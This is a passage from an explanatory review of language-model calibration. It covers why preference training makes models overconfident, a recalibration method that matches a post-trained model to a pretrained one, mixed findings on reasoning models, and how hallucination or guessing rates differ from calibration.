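| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8% | 2.2% | 25.1% | 5.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 27.4% | 7.4% |

A temperature fitted on similar questions removed most of the calibration error in Llama and Mistral, so their miscalibration on these questions was mainly general overconfidence. A temperature fitted on Alpaca made Llama and Vicuna less well calibrated. The amount of overconfidence that post-training causes therefore varies by task, and no single temperature can correct it on every task.

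Vicuna had the lowest ECE of the four models on multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues say it was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its developers used only supervised fine-tuning on conversations. This may be why it was less overconfident than the other three models, which were trained with DPO. On open questions, however, Vicuna had the highest error of the four, while Mistral's error was far lower than on multiple-choice questions. So the effect of post-training on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence.

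### Why post-training causes overconfidence

The most general explanation is that rewards favour the best answer over accurate probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the model's average reward is 0.52 when it chooses in those proportions and 0.60 when it always chooses the likelier answer. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%.

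Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits this effect. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β at 0.1, the odds of the likelier answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, so its probability goes from 60% to 92%. DPO is designed to reach the same kind of solution without a separate reward model, so it can cause the same overconfidence.

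Nakkiran and colleagues' theory similarly implies that training on rewards or preferences removes the incentive to correct miscalibrated confidence. Instruction tuning still uses cross-entropy, which may explain why it often harms calibration less. But it rewards calibration on the responses in its training examples, and those examples may differ greatly from the questions users ask. Several passes over a small set of examples can also lead to overfitting.

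Leng, Huang and colleagues report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models, which score responses during preference training, tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. A language model trained on these scores learns to express high confidence. To correct this, the researchers either train the reward model to prefer high confidence only in good answers or adjust the reward directly.

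### Recalibrating a model with its pretrained version

Luo and colleagues fit a post-trained model's temperature without labelled examples. They give the pretrained and post-trained models the same questions, then choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

The method overcorrects when it is applied to every question. When the two models choose different answers, the pretrained model gives a low probability to the post-trained model's choice. That choice is often right because post-training tends to improve accuracy. Matching the probabilities therefore makes the post-trained model underconfident. Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for such a question is infinite if the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below one divided by the number of answer options.

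This is true with two options but not always with more. For example, if the post-trained model's scores are 5, 4.9, 0 and 0, and the pretrained model gives the first two options 20% and 80%, the best temperature is about 1. Still, the temperature rose steadily when the researchers fitted it only on questions where the models disagreed.

Their solution is to use only the questions on which the models agree. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the pretrained model's confidence is a reasonable guide for both. The table gives ECE on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects.

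| Post-trained model | No correction | Matched to pretrained model | Temperature from labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The method worked about as well without labels as ordinary temperature scaling did with them, partly because temperature scaling had few labelled questions per subject to learn from. Much of the remaining ECE may be noise, since MMLU has only about 250 test questions per subject on average.

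A small pretrained model can help to calibrate a much more capable post-trained one, even if the two are unrelated. Luo and colleagues used three much smaller pretrained models to correct the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, depending on which one they used. Gemma 3 12B, the best calibrated of the three, gave the best result.

The method also brought the Llama 3.1 versions from all three stages of post-training to an ECE between 4.6% and 6.0%. Before correction, the Brier score was 0.237 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.282 for the DPO and reinforcement learning versions. After correction, all three scored 0.212 or 0.213. On this test, DPO and reinforcement learning seem to have exaggerated the model's confidence without making that confidence less informative, unless a gain in accuracy hid a loss of information.

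### Reasoning models

Developers typically train reasoning models with reinforcement learning or on reasoning produced by another model. Studies from 2025 disagree about whether this training makes the models' stated confidence better calibrated.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for reasoning models. They were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered six reasoning models on six datasets. Their calibration also improved over the course of their reasoning.

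To find out whether training or the reasoning itself was responsible, the researchers put three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning into the prompts of ordinary models. The models became better calibrated on all three measures and both datasets used in this test. Reasoning in this style therefore seems to help even without special training.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found more mixed results in *Thinking Out Loud* (2025). Fine-tuning on reasoning examples improved the calibration of stated confidence on tasks that require reasoning, and reinforcement learning improved it further. But on factual questions, reasoning models were much less likely to say they did not know the answer.

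Mei, Zhang and colleagues found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) that reasoning models were usually overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. When the researchers asked models to examine their own reasoning critically, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less well calibrated.

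In *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth tested a different skill, judging how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models chose the right confidence level 48.7% of the time, and letting them reason longer made them more overconfident. Models that could search for evidence were right 89.3% of the time.

Some of these findings are compatible. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be overconfident. Reasoning can improve calibration up to a point and then worsen it, if the model uses the extra time to justify an answer it has already chosen. Longer reasoning also can't supply a missing fact, which may be why searching helped so much in the test of expert confidence.

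The studies conflict on whether calibration improves as reasoning continues. Yoon and colleagues followed confidence through individual chains of reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning, so the disagreement may come from their methods. Higher accuracy may also explain part of reasoning's benefit to calibration, since rankings of thinking and non-thinking modes often reverse after controlling for accuracy.

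The underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues observed after reasoning is compatible with the favourable results. They measured agreement among sampled answers, whereas the studies with favourable results asked models to state their confidence. A model can give different answers on different attempts, which lowers agreement, and still judge each completed attempt well.

### How often models guess

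Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a related behaviour with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

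Leading models differ greatly on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model can know a lot and still guess often.

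The rate can also change quickly between generations. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, although Artificial Analysis (2026) found only a modest gain in accuracy. Such a large drop with so little new knowledge suggests that training strongly affects how readily a model answers.

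Guessing is related to calibration because a model must estimate its own reliability to decide when to decline. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model with well-calibrated confidence could apply that rule directly. If training gives no credit for declining and no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing improves the expected score even at 5% confidence.

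But the guessing rate does not measure calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions, with 90% confidence in its answers to 600 and 30% in its answers to the other 400. The table shows the results of two rules for when to answer.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 660 | 340 | 0 | 100% |
| Answer only above 50% confidence | 540 | 60 | 400 | 13% |

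The two rows differ only in the model's rule for answering. Its confidences are the same in both, so its calibration is too. A model that declines almost every question has a low guessing rate however poorly calibrated it is. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. To learn whether Gemini 4 is better calibrated than GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers would need each model's confidence in every answer, including those it would normally withhold.
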